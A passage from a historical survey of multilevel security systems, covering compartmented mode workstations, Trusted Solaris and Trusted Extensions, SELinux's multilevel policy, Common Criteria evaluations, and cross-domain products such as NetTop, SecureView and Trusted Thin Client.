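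4. If the analyst has permission, the Selection Manager asks for confirmation.
5. The Selection Manager requests the text from the Secret program and stores it in a window of its own. The Secret program can no longer change it.
6. The analyst inspects the text and either approves or cancels the transfer.
7. The Selection Manager copies the text to the Unclassified program, and the text takes the Unclassified label.

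The inspection in step 6 matters because the Secret program supplies the text, and a Trojan horse could supply something other than the highlighted sentence. Carson and colleagues complained that an earlier product from SecureWare let programs change the data after the user had approved it, or receive it before approval. They were promoting a rival design, but the weakness they describe is real.

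Trusted Solaris used the same kind of program. Its confirmation box listed the labels and owners of both windows and the type and size of the data, and could show the contents as text or raw hexadecimal. A timer showed how long the user had left to decide. The user was in effect doing the job of a guard's human reviewer, and could easily miss data hidden in a document's spacing or in a picture. According to Oracle, administrators could turn off the confirmation for some types of transfer.

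IBM's standard settings let every user paste upward, from Unclassified to Secret. To do this, the Secret program had to send a request down to the Unclassified one, and that request could carry a message. The Selection Manager therefore made the request from its own window and hid the Secret program's identity. A Trojan horse could still try to signal by timing its requests, but the user would see an unexpected confirmation box each time.

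DIA also required workstations to save and audit what users pasted. Jess Worthington of the database company Informix told Nextgov that such requirements had produced some "very slow and bulky" systems.

Ted Toth, who was working on labeled windows for Linux, reported in *trusted X and cut&paste* (2007) that then-current terminal programs used the copying protocol in ways that the older selection managers could not handle. Toth did not think it was practical to patch every program.

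### Information labels that floated

The label rules gave users a reason to overclassify their work. Carson and colleagues explain that people tended to work at the highest label they could because it let them read everything. Under the no-write-down rule, even their trivial notes got that label.

DIA therefore required a second label, the information label, in addition to the sensitivity label that earlier systems had used. The sensitivity label controlled access and changed only when an authorized user changed it. The information label described how sensitive the contents seemed to be and did not affect access. It could also include markings such as NOFORN, which means that foreigners may not see the document.

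The information label changed as data moved. When a process read a file, the system combined the file's information label with that of the process. When the process wrote to another file, the system combined the labels again and put the result on that file. Users called this floating. For two labels with levels *l*, compartments *C* and markings *M*, the combined label is

(max(*l*<sub>1</sub>, *l*<sub>2</sub>), *C*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *C*<sub>2</sub>, *M*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *M*<sub>2</sub>).

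John Woodward of MITRE wrote DIA's guide to the label format, which Sun reissued as Sun Microsystems' *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling* (1997). The workstation stored compartments and markings as strings of bits and combined them with a logical "or," which gives a 1 wherever either string has a 1. The guide includes this example:

| | Compartments | Markings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First label | 10100000 | 00001111 |
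| Second label | 11010001 | 11000000 |
| Combined label | 11110001 | 11001111 |

Some markings, such as permission to release a report to an ally, should carry over to a combined report only if both sources have them. The format allowed a 0 to stand for such a marking, so the "or" kept it only when both labels had it.

Suppose an analyst starts a memo in a Top Secret window. The memo's sensitivity label is Top Secret, but its information label begins as Unclassified. The analyst pastes in a paragraph with a Secret information label, which raises the memo's information label to Secret. The window's title bar now reads SECRET [TOP SECRET], with the sensitivity label in brackets. Only people cleared for Top Secret can open the memo, but an official deciding whether to downgrade it can see that Secret would probably be enough.

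The scheme could not track which words in a document were sensitive. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* (1997) explains that if a user with a Secret information label edited an Unclassified document, the document's label rose to Secret because the edit might have added something sensitive. A process that had read one Secret file would therefore mark everything it wrote afterward as Secret, even text that wasn't sensitive. Unless users noticed and lowered the information labels by hand, the labels drifted upward, as ADEPT-50's had, and became less informative.

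Labels on smaller pieces of data would have helped. In *Fine Grained Labeling* (1991), Picciotto and Vukelich wrote that every CMW evaluated by then labeled only whole files. They built a version of MITRE's prototype that could label each byte, and concluded that an operating system could do this with fairly few changes. But they did not study how this would affect applications or their speed, and they noted a common belief that such a system could never be fast enough.

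Sun dropped information labels in Trusted Solaris 7. According to Oracle's transition guide for that release, the system would treat any information label from an older machine as the lowest label, and labels no longer floated. Sun also removed 14 privileges that had let programs change information labels or keep them from floating. The guide gives no reason. One likely reason is that no customer still insisted on the labels, since DIA had "orphaned" the CMW by 1996, as Nextgov put it. The labels also took work to maintain and did not protect anything.

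### From SunOS MLS to Trusted Solaris 8

Sun's first labeled systems were SunOS MLS and SunOS CMW, named after its older UNIX. Trusted Solaris replaced them, according to Oracle's *trusted_extensions(7)* (2022).

In 1996, Sun was one of five major CMW vendors, along with Hewlett-Packard, Digital, IBM and the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO). Sun estimated the worldwide market at about $100 million and charged $995 a copy, which it said was as much as $2,000 less than its competitors. Other estimates varied widely. The installations that Nextgov could count were small:

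| User | Workstations | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Mobility Command | 350 to 400 deployed | Command and control |
| F-22 fighter program | 100 deployed, perhaps 2,500 later | Maintenance and repair |
| Defense Message System | 57 active, 50 about to be deployed, 600 more on order | Issuing cryptographic keys and certificates |

All three used SCO's product. Air Mobility Command, the successor to the Military Airlift Command, chose it partly because it could run Windows 3.1 programs. The Defense Message System's machines did a single fixed job, much like a guard, rather than showing an analyst data at several classifications at once.

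Trusted Solaris was a separate operating system with its own modified kernel, so Sun had to carry the security changes forward from one Solaris version to the next. The last separate version was Trusted Solaris 8. eWEEK's review *Trusted Solaris 8*, published shortly before Solaris 10 came out, still listed a starting price of $995 per seat. By then, Sun was planning to make the product an add-on to ordinary Solaris.

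### One zone for each label

Sun released that addition, Trusted Extensions, with an update to Solaris 10 in November 2006, and made it part of Solaris itself in 2008. Glenn Faden, the system's architect, stresses that it was a new design rather than a port of Trusted Solaris to a newer kernel (Faden 2012).

The new design used zones, a Solaris 10 feature that divides one running operating system into several environments. Each zone has its own files, processes and settings, and a program inside it runs as if the zone were the whole machine. Trusted Extensions gave each zone one label. A global zone, closed to ordinary users, ran the desktop's trusted parts and managed the other zones.

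Oracle's *Transition to the Solaris Trusted Extensions Release* explains how this enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules. Take a machine with a Secret zone and an Unclassified zone:

- A Secret program opens a Secret file in its own zone, as it would on ordinary Solaris.
- The same program can open an Unclassified file because the Secret zone has a read-only view of the Unclassified zone's shared directory. It cannot save changes there.
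- An Unclassified program cannot open a Secret file because the system does not let its zone attach a file system with a higher label.

The system applied the rules when it decided which file systems each zone could mount and whether the zone could write to them, so it did not need to compare labels each time a program opened a file.

Zones helped ordinary programs because many of them keep data in a file with a fixed name. A mail system, for instance, puts everyone's incoming messages in one place. On an older CMW, copies of the program running at different labels all tried to use the same file, and the label rules stopped some of them. Picciotto and Vukelich considered this the most important reason that applications needed exemptions from the rules. Vendors had added the hidden directories described above as a partial remedy. With zones, each label had its own mail system, settings and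 copy of every fixed file, so the programs no longer conflicted. An administrator could install the same program at several labels without customizing it for each one.

Zones resemble Digital's plan to separate classifications by virtual machine on the VAX. But Digital put a small kernel beneath complete copies of VMS, while all the zones on a Solaris machine share one large kernel. A serious flaw in that kernel could expose data at every label.

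### What Trusted Extensions gave up

Sun stopped storing a label with each file, according to the list of removed features in *Solaris Trusted Extensions Transition Guide* (2009). A file instead took its label from the zone or computer that owned its file system. To change the label, a user had to move the file to another zone's file system.

Trusted Extensions also removed writing upward, except through named pipes, which are one-way channels between programs. Trusted Solaris could raise the label of a mail message, but the separate mail systems in Trusted Extensions could not. Someone with Secret and Unclassified mail had to switch workspaces to read both, according to Oracle. Sun also removed the programming interfaces for information labels, so any program that used them needed changes.

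The design was awkward for sites with many compartments, because an administrator had to install and maintain a separate zone for each label in use. If analysts can have any combination of 10 compartments, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible labels at each level, though few sites would use them all. Vasiliev (2013), in *Understanding and Using Trusted Extensions in Oracle Solaris 11*, warned that creating just two zones automatically could take up to 20 minutes.

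Faden acknowledged that the first release lacked some of the flexibility and scalability of Trusted Solaris 8. Oracle restored part of this in Solaris 11.1, which again allowed each file and directory to have its own label. This required specially created file systems, which followed the same directory rule as Multics. Authorized users could now relabel a file immediately, without copying it. Several zones could also share a label, so a database and a web server at the same classification could run in separate zones.

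### The end of the multilevel desktop

Oracle's multilevel desktop disappeared because the software it was built on changed. It was a modified version of GNOME 2, a free desktop also common on Linux. By 2015, GNOME's developers no longer supported that version, and Oracle chose to move Solaris to GNOME 3, which had a completely different interface. Dynamic Systems, a technology contractor, writes that Oracle saw no obvious way to rebuild the labeled windows on GNOME 3 and removed them from the Solaris source code that year. Customers lost the desktop when they upgraded to Solaris 11.4 in 2018. They could not stay on 11.3 for long because Oracle was winding down support for it.

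Oracle kept the rest of Trusted Extensions, including labeled zones, as an option that is off by default. It also added labels for files and processes to standard Solaris. Oracle's *Trusted Extensions Configuration and Administration* (2020) notes that Trusted Extensions, unlike standard Solaris, prevents programs from writing to objects with lower labels.

The Trojan horse attack on the analyst's *targets* file would succeed again under the standard policy, even though an uncleared person could not open the file directly. Oracle presents the feature as a defense against data loss, and it may well prevent careless disclosures. The two environments cannot share labeled file systems because their policies differ.

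Both environments still use the label format that Woodward wrote for DIA. Oracle's *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling* (2017), part of the Solaris 11.4 manuals, begins by citing the workstation criteria that DIA published in 1991.

Some customers still depended on the desktop after Oracle removed it. In 2019, Dynamic Systems hired Faden, who had retired from Oracle two years earlier, to rebuild it for them. Faden used MATE, a free desktop that looks like GNOME 2 but runs on newer software, and brought back the trusted stripe, the Selection Manager and labeled windows on Solaris 11.4. Dynamic Systems does not name its customers, say how many there are or date its account of the work. No agency seems to have said publicly that it still uses the desktop, so the evidence that it is still a supported product in 2026 comes only from Dynamic Systems, a small contractor.

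## Labels in Linux and Solaris and their Common Criteria certificates

Over the years, features that computer makers had first built for military customers entered the standard versions of UNIX and Linux one at a time. Labels came last, and Sun completed the move when it turned Trusted Solaris into an extension of ordinary Solaris. By 2008, two mainstream products, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 and Solaris 10, could enforce labels and had certificates for it. The evaluators tested the label rules but assumed that neither the users nor the network would be hostile.

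### How the features moved

The features that the Orange Book required at C2 were the first to move into mainstream systems. Traditional UNIX permissions distinguish only a file's owner, one group and everyone else, while an access control list can name individual users, as Multics allowed. IBM and atsec's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux Version 5 Security Target* (2007) lists access control lists and a dedicated audit system among the product's additions to standard UNIX. If the system lacked the resources to record a process's actions, the process had to wait, and if the shortage was permanent, the kernel stopped the machine.

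On traditional UNIX, a program that needs one of the superuser's powers gets all of them. Compartmented mode workstations divided these powers into separate privileges. Sun also brought this division from Trusted Solaris into ordinary Solaris, along with roles that give each administrator only the powers for one job. Sun Microsystems' *Solaris 10 11/06 Trusted Extensions Security Target* (2008) describes a further limit, under which a process, even one run by the superuser, can use a privilege only if its zone also has it.

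Linux gained labels through SELinux, which the NSA released in 2000 and which uses the type enforcement that LOCK pioneered. Linus Torvalds, who runs Linux development, did not want to build one security design into the kernel, so developers added the Linux Security Modules hooks, points in the kernel's code where it calls a separate module to decide whether to allow an access. Linux 2.6, released in 2003, included both the hooks and SELinux.

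TrustedBSD added similar hooks to FreeBSD, with modules for the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules. Smack, a simpler label module by Casey Schaufler, joined the Linux kernel in 2008.

### How SELinux stores and checks a label

SELinux gives every process and file a security context with four fields: an SELinux user, a role, a type and a level. Red Hat's *Using Multi-Level Security (MLS)*, part of the manual for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, gives this example for an ordinary user:

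`user_u:user_r:user_t:s1`

The last field is the multilevel label. Red Hat's policy has 16 levels, from s0 to s15, and 1,024 categories, from c0 to c1023. The field can also hold a range, such as s1-s2, for a user who may work at more than one level.

Suppose this user's program tries to read a file in a home directory whose type is `user_home_t` and whose level is s2.

1. The kernel checks the ordinary permissions and any access control list. If they forbid the access, it stops there.
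2. The kernel reaches a hook and passes the request to SELinux.
3. SELinux looks for a rule that lets processes of type `user_t` read files of type `user_home_t`. It refuses any access that no rule allows.
4. SELinux compares the levels. The process is at s1, which does not dominate s2, so SELinux refuses the read even though the first three steps allowed it.

A process can write to a file only if both have the same level. Red Hat calls this rule "write equality," and the Pentagon's Multics used it for files.

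Type enforcement also controls exemptions from the level rule. An administrator exempts a program's type, and the type rules still limit which files the program can access. LOCK contained its trusted processes in the same way. The manual's example is much looser because it exempts `user_t`, the type for all ordinary users. These users can then modify a file below their current level, and the file's label rises to that level.

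### Turning the multilevel policy on

Red Hat Enterprise Linux normally runs the "targeted" policy, which confines network services and other likely victims of attack but leaves most login sessions alone. To replace it with the multilevel policy, an administrator has to:

1. Install the package `selinux-policy-mls`.
2. Edit SELinux's configuration file to select the `mls` policy and "permissive" mode, in which SELinux logs forbidden accesses without blocking them.
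3. Schedule a relabeling of every file on the machine, then restart it.
4. Search the log for accesses that SELinux would have blocked, and fix the causes.
5. Switch to "enforcing" mode and restart again.

The administrator then assigns a level or range to each user. Accounts created under another policy do not work.

Step 4 is the hard one. Red Hat warns that most systems show many denials after the switch and that many of these denials "are not trivial to fix." If the administrator skips permissive mode, the machine may not start.

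The finished system is stricter than ordinary Linux. The superuser can no longer read everything. A user who logs in remotely through SSH cannot change levels by default, because SELinux treats only the machine's own console as a secure terminal. However, the system administrator can also change the security policy by default, until someone disables the module that allows it.

Red Hat also tells customers not to use the multilevel policy on a machine that runs the X Window System. Analysts therefore cannot use the policy to display windows at several levels on one screen, as they can on a compartmented mode workstation.

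### Support and use in 2026

Red Hat still ships and documents the multilevel policy, but describes it as suited to "rigidly controlled environments such as the military" and a poor match for typical uses. The US military's own rules now discourage it. *RHEL 10 must enable the SELinux targeted policy* (2026) is a rule in the hardening guide that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes for Defense Department computers. Its description allows the targeted policy "or a more specialized policy," which could include the multilevel one, but inspectors must report a machine if its policy has any name except "targeted." A defense site that enforces classification labels with Red Hat's policy therefore fails a medium-severity check and presumably has to justify the exception in writing.

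Neither Red Hat nor the department seems to have published how many machines run the multilevel policy. The available evidence suggests that few do.

Categories are used far more widely than sensitivity levels. According to Red Hat's *Configuring Multi-Category Security for data confidentiality*, the targeted policy uses them for containers, virtual machines and OpenShift, Red Hat's system for running large numbers of containers. Each container normally gets its own pair of categories, so a program that breaks out of one container cannot read the files of another. Everything stays at level s0, and nobody needs a clearance. Many companies thus depend on a field designed for military labels, but they use it to separate programs at the same level rather than to stop data from moving to a lower one.

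### What the Labeled Security Protection Profile required

The NSA issued the Labeled Security Protection Profile on October 8, 1999, to carry the Orange Book's class B1 over to the Common Criteria. A companion, the Controlled Access Protection Profile, did the same for C2. A system conforming to the labeled profile had to identify its users, keep an audit log, support permissions for individual users, and put labels on users, processes and data. It also had to stop a process from reading data above its level and from moving data to a lower level.

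The profile left many conditions for the customer to meet. Sun's security target, the document in which a vendor defines what evaluators will check, marks the assumptions that came from the profile. Under these assumptions, the site has procedures for granting clearances, labeling imported data and marking output. Administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and users cooperate "in a benign environment." Every other computer on the network is also assumed to follow the same policy under the same management.

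Like B1, the profile did not require a kernel small enough to analyze or a search for covert channels. Vendors usually combined it with EAL4, the fourth of seven levels that measure how much evidence evaluators examine. At EAL4 they read the design documents and part of the source code, repeat some of the vendor's tests and attempt some attacks. The version of the Common Criteria then in force required them to show resistance only to attackers with "low" potential, and did not require covert channel analysis below EAL5.

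Sun Microsystems' security target claims protection against "inadvertent or casual" attempts to breach security and excludes determined attempts by hostile, well-funded attackers. It also assumes that the data is worth "moderately intensive" attacks, an assumption taken from a third profile, which covered roles. Neither statement appears in the certificate, so buyers who read only that document did not see them.

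### The Red Hat and Solaris certificates

Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 and Solaris 10 Trusted Extensions both met all three profiles at EAL4, augmented by a requirement for tracking and repairing reported flaws. The results appear in the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report IBM Red Hat Enterprise Linux Version 5* (2007) and Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Certification Report EAL 4+ Evaluation of Solaris 10 Release 11/06 Trusted Extensions* (2008).

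| | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 | Solaris 10 11/06 Trusted Extensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | IBM | Sun |
| Laboratory | atsec, Austin | CGI, Ottawa |
| Hardware | IBM System x, System p and System z; IBM servers with AMD Opteron processors | Sun UltraSPARC workstations and servers; machines with AMD Opteron or Intel Xeon processors |
| Product released | March 2007 | November 2006 |
| Certificate | June 7, 2007 | June 11, 2008 |
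| Release to certificate | About 12 weeks | About 19 months |
| Left out | Graphical desktop; Kerberos, token and smartcard logins; network printers when labels are on; USB and FireWire devices plugged in while the system runs | Accessibility features of one desktop; management console add-ons; startup firmware; protection of data traveling between machines |

IBM wanted a Linux rival to Trusted Solaris. InternetNews' *IBM Helps Red Hat to EAL 4 Certification* quotes Dan Frye, an IBM vice president, as saying that Sun had held much of the market for such systems and that many customers were asking for the same from Linux.

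The evaluation ran alongside development, so it took much longer than the 12 weeks between release and certificate. The first draft of the security target dates from July 25, 2005, more than 22 months before the certificate. Sun waited longer after release, partly because it split the work into two stages. It got a certificate for Solaris 10 11/06 without labels on November 6, 2007, and one for Trusted Extensions seven months later.

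The laboratory, atsec, was fairly close to the Red Hat project. Two of its employees wrote the security target, according to the document's history page, and atsec then evaluated the product against it. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership, the evaluator watched IBM's team run tests, joined discussions while the product and tests were being developed, and therefore trusted the team's results. The evaluator repeated all the automated tests and added 12 more. Four of the new tests concerned labels, including one that checked whether the policy followed the Bell-LaPadula rules. The added tests mainly checked that features worked, such as the rejection of trivial passwords, and none resembled the break-ins that the B2 evaluators attempted on Multics.

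The security target went through 13 versions, several revised after comments from evaluators, but the final glossary still has a backwards definition of dominance, which is central to the policy. Under its definition, label A dominates label B if A's categories are a subset of B's. An analyst cleared for Secret with no categories could then read a Secret file in a nuclear weapons category. The software probably applied the rule correctly, since the evaluator tested it.

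IBM's certified configuration included a package that set up the machine to match the evaluation. In 2008 Red Hat disclosed that this package left a login configuration file writable by anyone, so an ordinary user could take over the system. Customers could install a corrected package, but their machines then no longer matched the evaluated configuration.

Oracle (2008) faced the same conflict in its configuration guide for Oracle Enterprise Linux 5, which it adapted from IBM's. The guide strongly recommends installing security patches but acknowledges that a patched system differs from the one evaluated. It allows the Postfix mail server only in the mode without labels, and it excludes machines that are connected directly to the internet or serve potentially hostile users.

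Red Hat's certificate also covered the unlabeled mode, in which a customer could switch SELinux off. A site could therefore run the certified product without enforcing any labels. Other hardware makers had to pay for their own evaluations of nearly the same software. HP got its certificate in July 2007, as atsec's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 Independently Certified at Common Criteria EAL4+* (2007) announced, and Silicon Graphics prepared one for version 5.1 the next year.

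The Solaris evaluation was broader in that it included two desktops with labeled windows. Communications Security Establishment Canada describes the penetration testing as "limited." The testers checked that Sun's patches closed known holes, tried to disprove Sun's analysis of possible weaknesses, reran attacks from the earlier Solaris evaluation, and tried some ideas of their own. They found nothing exploitable "in the anticipated operating environment," which was the benign one described above.

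### What became of the profile

Germany's certification body published a successor profile for operating systems in 2010 that made labels an optional package. The US scheme had moved away from assurance levels by 2014, and its current profile for general-purpose operating systems has no label requirements. BAE's current certificate for STOP is based on a profile of that kind, so it does not cover label enforcement. The Solaris certificate expired on September 29, 2015, according to sec-certs.

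### Success, or features without the assurance

The migration can reasonably be called a success. The Air Force had wanted label enforcement in a standard commercial product since 1973, and Red Hat and Sun supplied it. Access control lists, audit logs and divided privileges are now so common that few administrators think of them as military features. Type enforcement runs by default on every new Red Hat server and limits what an intruder can do after taking over a network service. This helps even if the kernel contains flaws, because many intruders never attack the kernel.

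The case against these systems rests on the Anderson panel's requirement that the security mechanism be small enough to analyze completely. SELinux and Trusted Extensions put their label checks inside general-purpose kernels that nobody could analyze completely, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in a device driver can bypass every label on the machine. Lipner concludes that vendors and the government largely abandoned the Orange Book and its security model. Bob Blakley, an industry analyst whom atsec quoted praising certification, warned that ineffective security functions can be worse than none because they encourage users to take risks.

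Audit, privileges, roles and type enforcement are useful without high assurance because they make attacks harder to carry out or easier to trace. Classification labels are useful only to a site that will let people use a machine that holds data they must not see, which requires confidence that a skilled attacker cannot get around the labels. The 2007 evaluators assumed a "relatively benign environment," the phrase Karger and Schell used in 1974 for the only setting in which they would accept Multics with labels. Under the 1985 guidance, the Pentagon's original mix of Secret-cleared users and Top Secret data needed at least a B2 system, but Red Hat and Sun had met a profile derived from B1, the next class down.

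## One virtual machine or network per level instead of labels

While Red Hat and Sun were adding labels to general-purpose kernels, most defense demand was for a simpler arrangement. Agencies kept a separate network for each classification and bought equipment that let one person reach several of them from one desk. Meushaw and Simard invented NetTop, the NSA's version of this arrangement. In *NetTop Eight Years Later*, they call the arrangement "multiple single level" to avoid confusion with true multilevel security.

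An analyst writing a Secret report may want to check a place name in an unclassified database. On a multilevel system, one file system holds both, and the Secret word processor can open the unclassified file because the Bell-LaPadula rules allow reading down. With multiple single levels, the Secret environment has no connection to the database, so the analyst switches to an unclassified window, finds the name, and types it into the report. In exchange, the software in each environment doesn't need to process labels, because all the data there has the same classification.

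Government buyers call equipment of this kind a cross-domain access solution, while guards are transfer solutions. The Air Force Research Laboratory has developed both and lists them as separate products (AFRL, 2021).

### NetTop

In 1999 the NSA's Advisory Board warned that the government's most sensitive systems had come to depend on commercial software that could not protect them. The government bought too little of it to make vendors change. The board gave the agency's researchers a year to find a safe way to use such software.

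Tech Trend Notes (2000), an NSA magazine, describes the prototype, a laptop with 384 megabytes of memory. It ran Linux, with VMware's virtual machine software on top and three virtual machines inside:

1. The user worked in an unmodified copy of Windows NT.
2. The only network connection from Windows led to a second virtual machine, which encrypted everything.
3. A third machine filtered the traffic and connected to the internet, which carried the encrypted data to a protected network.

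Malicious code that took over Windows could not bypass the encryption because Windows had no other way to send data out. The researchers then added a second copy of Windows with direct access to the internet, so one laptop did the work of two computers at different security levels.

VMware let users copy and paste between virtual machines, but the researchers considered its clipboard unsafe. They designed a central server, the "Regrader," to check each transfer against a policy, remove hidden content and keep a log. The user had to take part using a hardware token, so that a compromised copy of Windows could not request a transfer by itself. The NSA's plan for the finished product left out the Regrader and prohibited moving any data between levels.

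Two groups tried to break NetTop. Seven NSA analysts spent ten weeks writing hostile programs inside a virtual machine. They could crash that machine, but the Linux host and the other virtual machines kept running. In 2001, 15 interns training in network security attacked a two-network version for 12 weeks. By then the host ran SELinux, with a policy so strict that the interns asked for a looser one to get started. Neither group found a fatal flaw, but the interns would recommend NetTop only for adjacent levels, such as Top Secret and Secret. They hesitated to endorse it for machines that also connected to unclassified networks.

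The first large customer was US Central Command, which needed access to many coalition networks after September 11, 2001, and was short of space and power. Its version connected to six networks. Users liked it, but support staff did not, partly because the NSA had not arranged round-the-clock help. When one copy of Windows crashed, an operator pressed the computer's reset button out of habit, which restarted every copy running on it.

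Formal decisions about NetTop's use took more than 18 months, and the NSA then approved it only for separating Top Secret from Secret. Meushaw and Simard write that its intended sites admitted only people cleared for the most sensitive connected network. Under the 1985 guidance, such a site has a risk index of 0 or 1, which calls for no more than a C2 or B1 system. NetTop reduced the number of computers on a desk, but it did not meet the Pentagon's original requirement for a machine shared by people with different clearances.

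### High Assurance Platform and SecureView

The NSA tried to go further with the High Assurance Platform, or HAP. eWeek's *Its No Secret* reported an agreement with VMware and General Dynamics to build a PC with up to six virtual machines for data from unclassified to Top Secret. Dobry's *High Assurance Platform (HAP) High Assurance Challenges* (2009) described three releases. The first, already on sale through Dell, kept levels apart and checked its own software at startup. The second would separate Top Secret from Secret, or Secret from unclassified. The third would cover the whole range, move data between levels, and admit users cleared only for the lowest level, which would have met the Pentagon's requirement. General Dynamics used HAP technology in its own product, TVE. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TVE Trusted Multilevel Computing Solution* describes TVE as separate virtual machines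 whose windows can share a screen.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed SecureView at the request of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It used Citrix's XenClient XT, a hypervisor (virtual machine monitor) that ran directly on the hardware. According to AFRL's *SecureView Overview* (2013), the designers assumed that attackers would take over the users' virtual machines, so they concentrated on containing them. They put the network driver in its own virtual machine and used Intel hardware to limit which memory each device could reach, as SCOMP had done. At startup, a security chip released the encryption keys only if the core software had not changed. Separate encrypted connections let one cable carry several classified networks.

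Users could switch between full-screen desktops or view windows from several levels with colored borders at the same time. Some keyboards changed color to show the level of the active window. AFRL's *SecureView* (2021) also describes a version for reaching the military's Secret network from home.

In 2013 a PC suitable for SecureView cost about $795. The license cost $249 through the laboratory, and continuing support started at $25 a seat. Intel estimated that for 10,000 users SecureView would cost up to 67 percent less than separate PCs for each network, and 45 percent less than thin clients. But Intel was a partner in the project and made the processors SecureView required.

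SecureView received its first authority to operate in August 2011 and joined the government's list of approved cross-domain products in April 2013. Unlike Common Criteria certificates, these approvals are decisions by agencies about connecting a product to their own networks.

Each level needs its own resources. Route Fifty's *Groundbreaking SecureView empowers intell analysts, protects data* (2013) gives a typical allowance of two to three gigabytes of memory per network. Wetsig's *AFRL-developed cross-domain access system expands across federal government* (2022) reports that some sites reach more than 30 domains from one workstation. At the 2013 rate, running 30 domains at once would take 60 to 90 gigabytes, though a site can use less by running the desktops on a server.

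SecureView also depended on a commercial supplier, Citrix, which stopped developing XenClient XT soon after SecureView 2.0 came out (Turicchi, 2017). The project survived because Citrix had released the code as open source.

### Secure thin clients

A thin client displays a desktop that runs on a remote server, and the client normally stores no user data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had sponsored the compartmented mode workstation, moved its analysts to thin clients in the 2000s. *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin* (Chen, 2006) describes Sun Ray terminals connected to servers that ran Trusted Solaris. Each server was physically connected to networks of different classifications, and users could open Windows or Solaris desktops. Some analysts had previously needed separate equipment for up to 11 networks.

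Trusted Computer Solutions, one of two companies with a NetTop license, developed a rival called Trusted Thin Client. Forcepoint later sold it, and Everfox sells it now. It works as follows:

1. A server called the Distribution Console has a separate network card for each network and assigns each card a classification.
2. The user logs in from the thin client, and the console checks the user's password and clearance.
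3. The thin client opens a window for each permitted network and shows a desktop running in that network's data center.
4. The user can type and click in any window, but the system blocks transfers of data from one level to another.

The product still relies on labels. Forcepoint says the console and the thin client both run SELinux, with the thin client in a multilevel configuration. But the labels apply to network connections and on-screen windows, so the Windows programs and files in the data centers do not need them. For sites connected to unclassified networks or the internet, Forcepoint removed some features, including support for USB drives and remote administration of the console.

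To move a file, the customer also has to buy a guard. Forcepoint's *Intelligence Community (IC)* describes an agency that bought both products and where two people review some transfers. Forcepoint estimated that replacing three workstations with one thin client for each of about 1,000 users would save a total of $426,000 a year in power. Forcepoint's *US Air Force Central Command* reports that thin clients replaced about 95 percent of the desktop computers in an air operations center at that command.

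### Deployment and the position in 2026

The newest count for the SecureView system comes from *SecureView*, a post by Adam, a director at the contractor Assured Information Security. Most of the figures below come from people who built, managed or sold the products.

| Product | Reported use | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Intelligence Agency thin clients | 10,000 users, with 8,000 more planned | 2006 | Chen |
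| NetTop | Several thousand machines | 2008 | Meushaw and Simard |
| SecureView | More than 16,000 users | 2022 | Wetsig |
| SecureView | More than 18,000 workstations at over 85 sites | 2025 or later | Adam |
| Trusted Thin Client | 1,648 seats at Air Force Central Command | Undated | Forcepoint |

Even if these numbers are somewhat exaggerated, they are far larger than the number of compartmented mode workstation installations that Nextgov counted in 1996. The Defense Intelligence Agency's thin clients show that Trusted Solaris had a substantial use in keeping connections to separate networks apart.

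SecureView and Trusted Thin Client both remain in production. In January 2025, Assured Information Security won a contract worth up to $300 million over ten years (Edwards, 2025). Adam says the contract will fund SecureView's development. HigherGov's *FA875025DB001-FA875025FB017* records a July 2025 order worth up to $95.2 million to deploy and maintain cross-domain access technology. Everfox announced in February 2026 that Microsoft had approved Trusted Thin Client for all its Azure clouds. *Kasm, Everfox to Provide Agencies Cross Domain Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Everfox agreed in August to combine Trusted Thin Client with Kasm's software for running desktops in containers.

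### Separation kernels

NetTop's isolation depended on Linux and VMware, which were much too large for anyone to analyze completely. In 1981, the British computer scientist John Rushby had proposed a smaller foundation called a separation kernel, which divides one computer into partitions and allows only the communication between them that a fixed configuration lists. The kernel needs no rules about classification levels such as Secret. The configuration can force data from a Secret partition through a filter on its way to an unclassified one, much like LOCK's assured pipelines. The kernel treats the filter as an ordinary partition, without the exemption that a trusted process would need.

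The NSA published a protection profile for separation kernels in 2007. In September 2008, INTEGRITY-178B, an aircraft operating system from Green Hills Software, received a certificate against it at EAL6 augmented, a higher level than Red Hat, Solaris or the XTS-400 had reached. The certificate covered the kernel on one PowerPC processor board. The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011 because meeting it did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system built on the kernel would protect classified data. The kernel could enforce its configuration and still leak secrets if the configuration or the filter was wrong.

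Separation kernels were used mainly in embedded systems, such as aircraft electronics. Meushaw and Simard acknowledged in 2008 that these kernels isolated partitions more reliably than NetTop did, but thought them less useful to office workers because the kernels could not run Windows.

### Karger's case for sharing

Paul Karger of IBM, who had earlier worked on the VAX security kernel, argued in *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors* (2005) that isolation left out much of what users wanted. He drew on experience with multilevel systems at the Defense Department. People at high levels want to read low-level data, so if every level has its own machine, each higher-level machine needs a copy of that data. Someone then has to keep the copies up to date, often by carrying disks between machines.

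A network connection does not easily solve this, because most protocols require the receiver to acknowledge data, and a Secret machine cannot acknowledge data from an unclassified one without breaking the no-write-down rule. A one-way link therefore needs a trusted machine in the middle, with enough storage to hold hours or days of traffic if the Secret machine stops accepting data.

Users also need to send some information to a lower level quickly. Karger's example is an analyst who learns from a spy's report that an enemy will attack at dawn. The analyst has to remove every clue to the spy's identity, make sure no program alters the warning during review, and get it to the defenders in time.

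Karger proposed a hypervisor with a shared file store. An unclassified virtual machine could read and write a virtual disk there, while a Secret one could only read it. The store would hold one copy of the data, and changes would be visible at once. It could be much simpler than an ordinary file system, since most of its files would be whole virtual disks of fixed size. Karger thought pure isolation made sense mainly for mainframes, which are expensive enough to be worth dividing, whereas small computers were so cheap that customers could buy several. He also expected NetTop's users to want to move data between levels "almost immediately".

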